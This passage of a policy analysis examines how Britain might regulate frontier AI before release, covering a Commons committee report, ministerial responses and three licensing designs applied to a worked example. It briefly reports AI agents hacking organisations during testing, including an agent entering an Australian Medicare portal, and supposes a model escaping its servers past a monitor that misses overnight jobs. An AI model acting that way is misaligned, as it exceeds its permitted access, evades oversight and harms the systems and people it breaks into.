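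Even on Smith's reading, the clause would create only half of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, because the government could demand tests but a developer would not have to wait for a decision before using its model. The bill's trigger is also poorly suited to testing before release. A developer would come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model. A model used only by the developer's own staff might never meet that condition.

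### *Guardrails for growth* and the government's reply

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest British proposal, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. Its inquiry had begun five weeks earlier with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions at the same session.

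The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. It listed insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment separately from the lack of safety evidence before release. Few other British proposals make this distinction, which is close to the one between permission to test a medicine and permission to sell it.

Several other gaps concern powers that either kind of control would need. The government has no legal right of access to models, no independent body has to verify a developer's safety claims, and no British authority can halt a deployment on safety grounds. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. The first gap on its list is that nobody has defined acceptable risk. Without a definition, a regulator could not refuse models consistently.

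The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation leaves open what should happen when AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees. The committee thought the government should make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. Rather than rely on one kind of law, it suggested combining targeted rules, digital rights, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

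On 29 November the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, and Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI stressed its uncertainty but warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

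Burnham responded with four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should be a force for good. The experts might work inside the developers' offices, where they could see a model before staff used it rather than only at launch. But the principles do not oblige a company to wait for the experts' verdict. When Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry thought intervention was needed.

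The next weekend, two very different answers came from within the British state. On Saturday 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, made her comparison between AI testing and the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter reports that she wanted independent testing to cover models with published weights too. She put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, compared with £80 million for AISI, though AISI's own figure is £66 million. On either figure, the world spends at least 25,000 times as much on AI as Britain spends on its main testing body.

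On Sunday the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing. He argued that Britain could do little alone, because companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, and that Britain might lose access to those models if it passed such a law. The government instead wants to agree common safeguards, the proposed Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham has not ruled out acting before those talks end.

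### One model under three rules

If ministers decided to act, they could choose among three designs. Under a notification rule, a company tells the regulator about a new model and can then start using it. Under the second design, it must wait for a fixed period and can then start if the regulator has not objected. Under prior authorisation, it cannot start until the regulator agrees in writing. UK medicine trials moved from the second design to the third in April 2026.

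Suppose an American company finishes training a model in California and has not decided whether to release it. The company wants 200 engineers in its London office to start using the model to write software on 1 March 2027. They will connect over the internet to servers in California, where the model runs. The model can edit the company's code and run programs. A monitor pauses anything suspicious, but through an oversight it does not cover overnight jobs.

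In all three designs, the trigger could be the first time anyone in the UK uses an unreleased model, for work or for a test, if the model is clearly more capable than the company's earlier models or has wider access. The trigger would have to depend on the location of staff as well as servers. Otherwise the company could avoid the rule by keeping its servers abroad.

The duty to file would fall on the company's British subsidiary, because a British court can easily fine it. The subsidiary might not have the information, since the parent company ran the tests. The law would therefore have to hold the subsidiary liable for any missing result, to give the parent a reason to send it.

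Under a notification rule, the company could submit a short file that identifies the exact version of the model, lists its tools and permissions, and names someone the regulator could phone at night. Under either of the other designs, the company would also have to submit its test results, explain how it monitors the model, and show that it can shut the model down.

| | Notification | Notification with 14 days to object | Prior authorisation |
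|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether London can start | The company | The company, unless the regulator objects | The regulator |
| If the regulator reads the file on 11 March | Staff have used the model for ten days. The regulator can ask the company to fix the monitor. | The regulator objects. Nobody in London has used the model. | The regulator approves the model on condition that the company fixes the monitor first. |
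| If the regulator does not read it until 25 March | Staff have used the model since 1 March. | Staff have used the model since 15 March. | Nobody in London has used the model. |
| What happens on refusal | The regulator cannot refuse. It needs a separate power to stop the model. | London stays on the old model while the company corrects the file and submits it again, or appeals. | London stays on the old model. The company can amend the application once, then appeal. |

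The second and third designs give noticeably different results only when the regulator is slow, as the MHRA was in 2023. In choosing between them, Parliament would decide whether the public or the company suffers when the regulator is understaffed.

A period to object can also turn into prior authorisation in practice. If the regulator can restart the period whenever it asks a question, a cautious official will ask one shortly before the period ends. Allowing only one such pause, as trial law does, would prevent this.

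Notification looks weak compared with the other two, but it would still give officials more information than the laws of New York and California do. A notice on the first day would let officials know that the model existed. If a British hospital then found an unknown AI agent in its systems, investigators would have a list of companies to call, which Hugging Face did not have in July.

Notification puts no pressure on companies to do the tests well. Carpenter and Ezell's point about incentives applies, since a company that can start regardless of what its file contains has little reason to improve the file. Penalties for false statements would help against lies but not against thin evidence. The company in the example made an honest mistake about its monitor and would have described the monitor accurately in its file.

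Prior authorisation has supporters in Britain. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a regulator with licensing requirements, the power to order a model's shutdown, and a group of scientists to advise it. At first, such a regulator would not have read enough files to tell a normal one from a worrying one. That is a practical reason to begin with notification, but the first dangerous model may arrive while the regulator is still learning, which is a reason to begin more strictly.

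Parliament could also combine the designs by requiring authorisation only for models that could reach outside systems or train other models. The company in the example would probably wait for permission, because its model can run programs and nobody would be watching it at night.

### Developers beyond Britain's reach

In all three versions of the example, the staff in California can start on 1 March. This is the most awkward fact for anyone who proposes a British rule. When the MHRA refuses a trial, volunteers in Leeds are protected from the drug even if the company tests it in Boston. But if a British regulator keeps a model from 200 engineers in London, the model can still escape from a server in California and break into a hospital's computers in Leeds.

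Something like this has already happened in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It is one of several cases Muncaster describes in which models hacked organisations during testing. Baker said the intrusion took months to detect and disclose. An Australian law about what staff may do in Australian offices would presumably have made no difference.

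But Reynolds's argument goes too far if it means that Britain has nothing to regulate. Google DeepMind has an American parent company but is headquartered in London, so a rule on internal use would apply directly to its British staff. Foreign developers with London offices also have employees and money in Britain. Similarly, the ban in trial law applies to what people do in the UK, so an American drug company has to obey it here even though the MHRA has no power over its laboratory in New Jersey.

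The law would have to go further to protect people in Britain from models running abroad. The October clause is meant to do this by giving the government direct powers over foreign developers. A developer that sells to British customers would probably comply to keep their business, but one that doesn't could ignore an order, and a British fine would be difficult to collect.

Ministers could also put pressure on customers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments from August that would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its products. Such an order is easy to enforce because the company that receives it is in Britain. But it would be a poor substitute for deciding whether a model is safe to test. The government would not have to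 send the supplier a copy, so a developer might never learn what it had done wrong. The order would also deprive British organisations of the supplier's technology, which Reynolds wants to avoid.

Some evidence supports his warning about access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. The UK had no law on frontier AI, so its 7% must come from other laws or from commercial decisions. If stricter AI rules explain the whole difference between the UK and the EU, they affected about one release in 25. That is a modest effect, but it would matter more if British cyber defenders lost access to the model they needed most.

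These figures cover products for customers. A rule on internal use would not stop the company in the example from selling its model in Britain later. The company could avoid the rule most simply by keeping its London staff on the old model or moving the work to California. Britain would then be more likely to lose research jobs than access to AI. Drug companies have made similar choices when Britain was slow to approve trials, and they still sell their medicines here.

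Reynolds also spoke as if the proposed law were meant to slow AI down. Metreweli had instead asked that independent researchers be able to examine models before companies sell them, and a fortnight's wait in one foreign country would hardly affect the pace of development. Reynolds's claims that the law would be too weak to influence American companies and that it would drive them away also seem to be in tension. They are compatible only if Britain is such a small market that developers would rather leave it than fill in the forms. That is possible if the law requires a strict and slow authorisation, but hard to believe if it requires only a notice that takes an afternoon to write.

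Holding off on AI legislation has not secured the UK access to frontier models either. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded from recent American restrictions that even allies could cut the UK off from critical technology, according to MLex. British customers lost Fable 5 in June and AISI lost early access to new models in September, although the UK had no AI law at the time. This weakens Reynolds's case but does not refute it, because a country that depends on foreign suppliers may still be wise not to give them another reason to withhold access.

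If the law had required AISI to test each model before London staff could use it, the White House's request in September would have made it impossible for American companies to comply, and Washington would in effect have decided which models British offices could use. AISI has since resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but a similar request could interrupt it again. A rule based on the developer's own file would be less vulnerable to such requests, and AISI could add its own tests when it can get the model.

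Britain could also accept foreign paperwork, as it already does for some medicine trials. An AI regulator could accept the risk report a company wrote for California or for the EU's code of practice, and ask only for what was missing. This would reduce the extra work of filing in Britain, so companies would have less reason to avoid releasing their models there.

The government's preference for international agreement fits Carpenter and Ezell's view that common rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Only an agreement that included the United States would deal with the servers in California. But countries often copy rules they have seen work elsewhere. Britain set up AISI in 2023 without waiting for a treaty, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States, Japan and Canada followed with their own institutes. A body that tests models by agreement is easier to copy than one that can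 refuse to authorise them. Of the three designs, notification would probably be the easiest for other countries to adopt, and Britain could have it running before the G20 finishes its talks.
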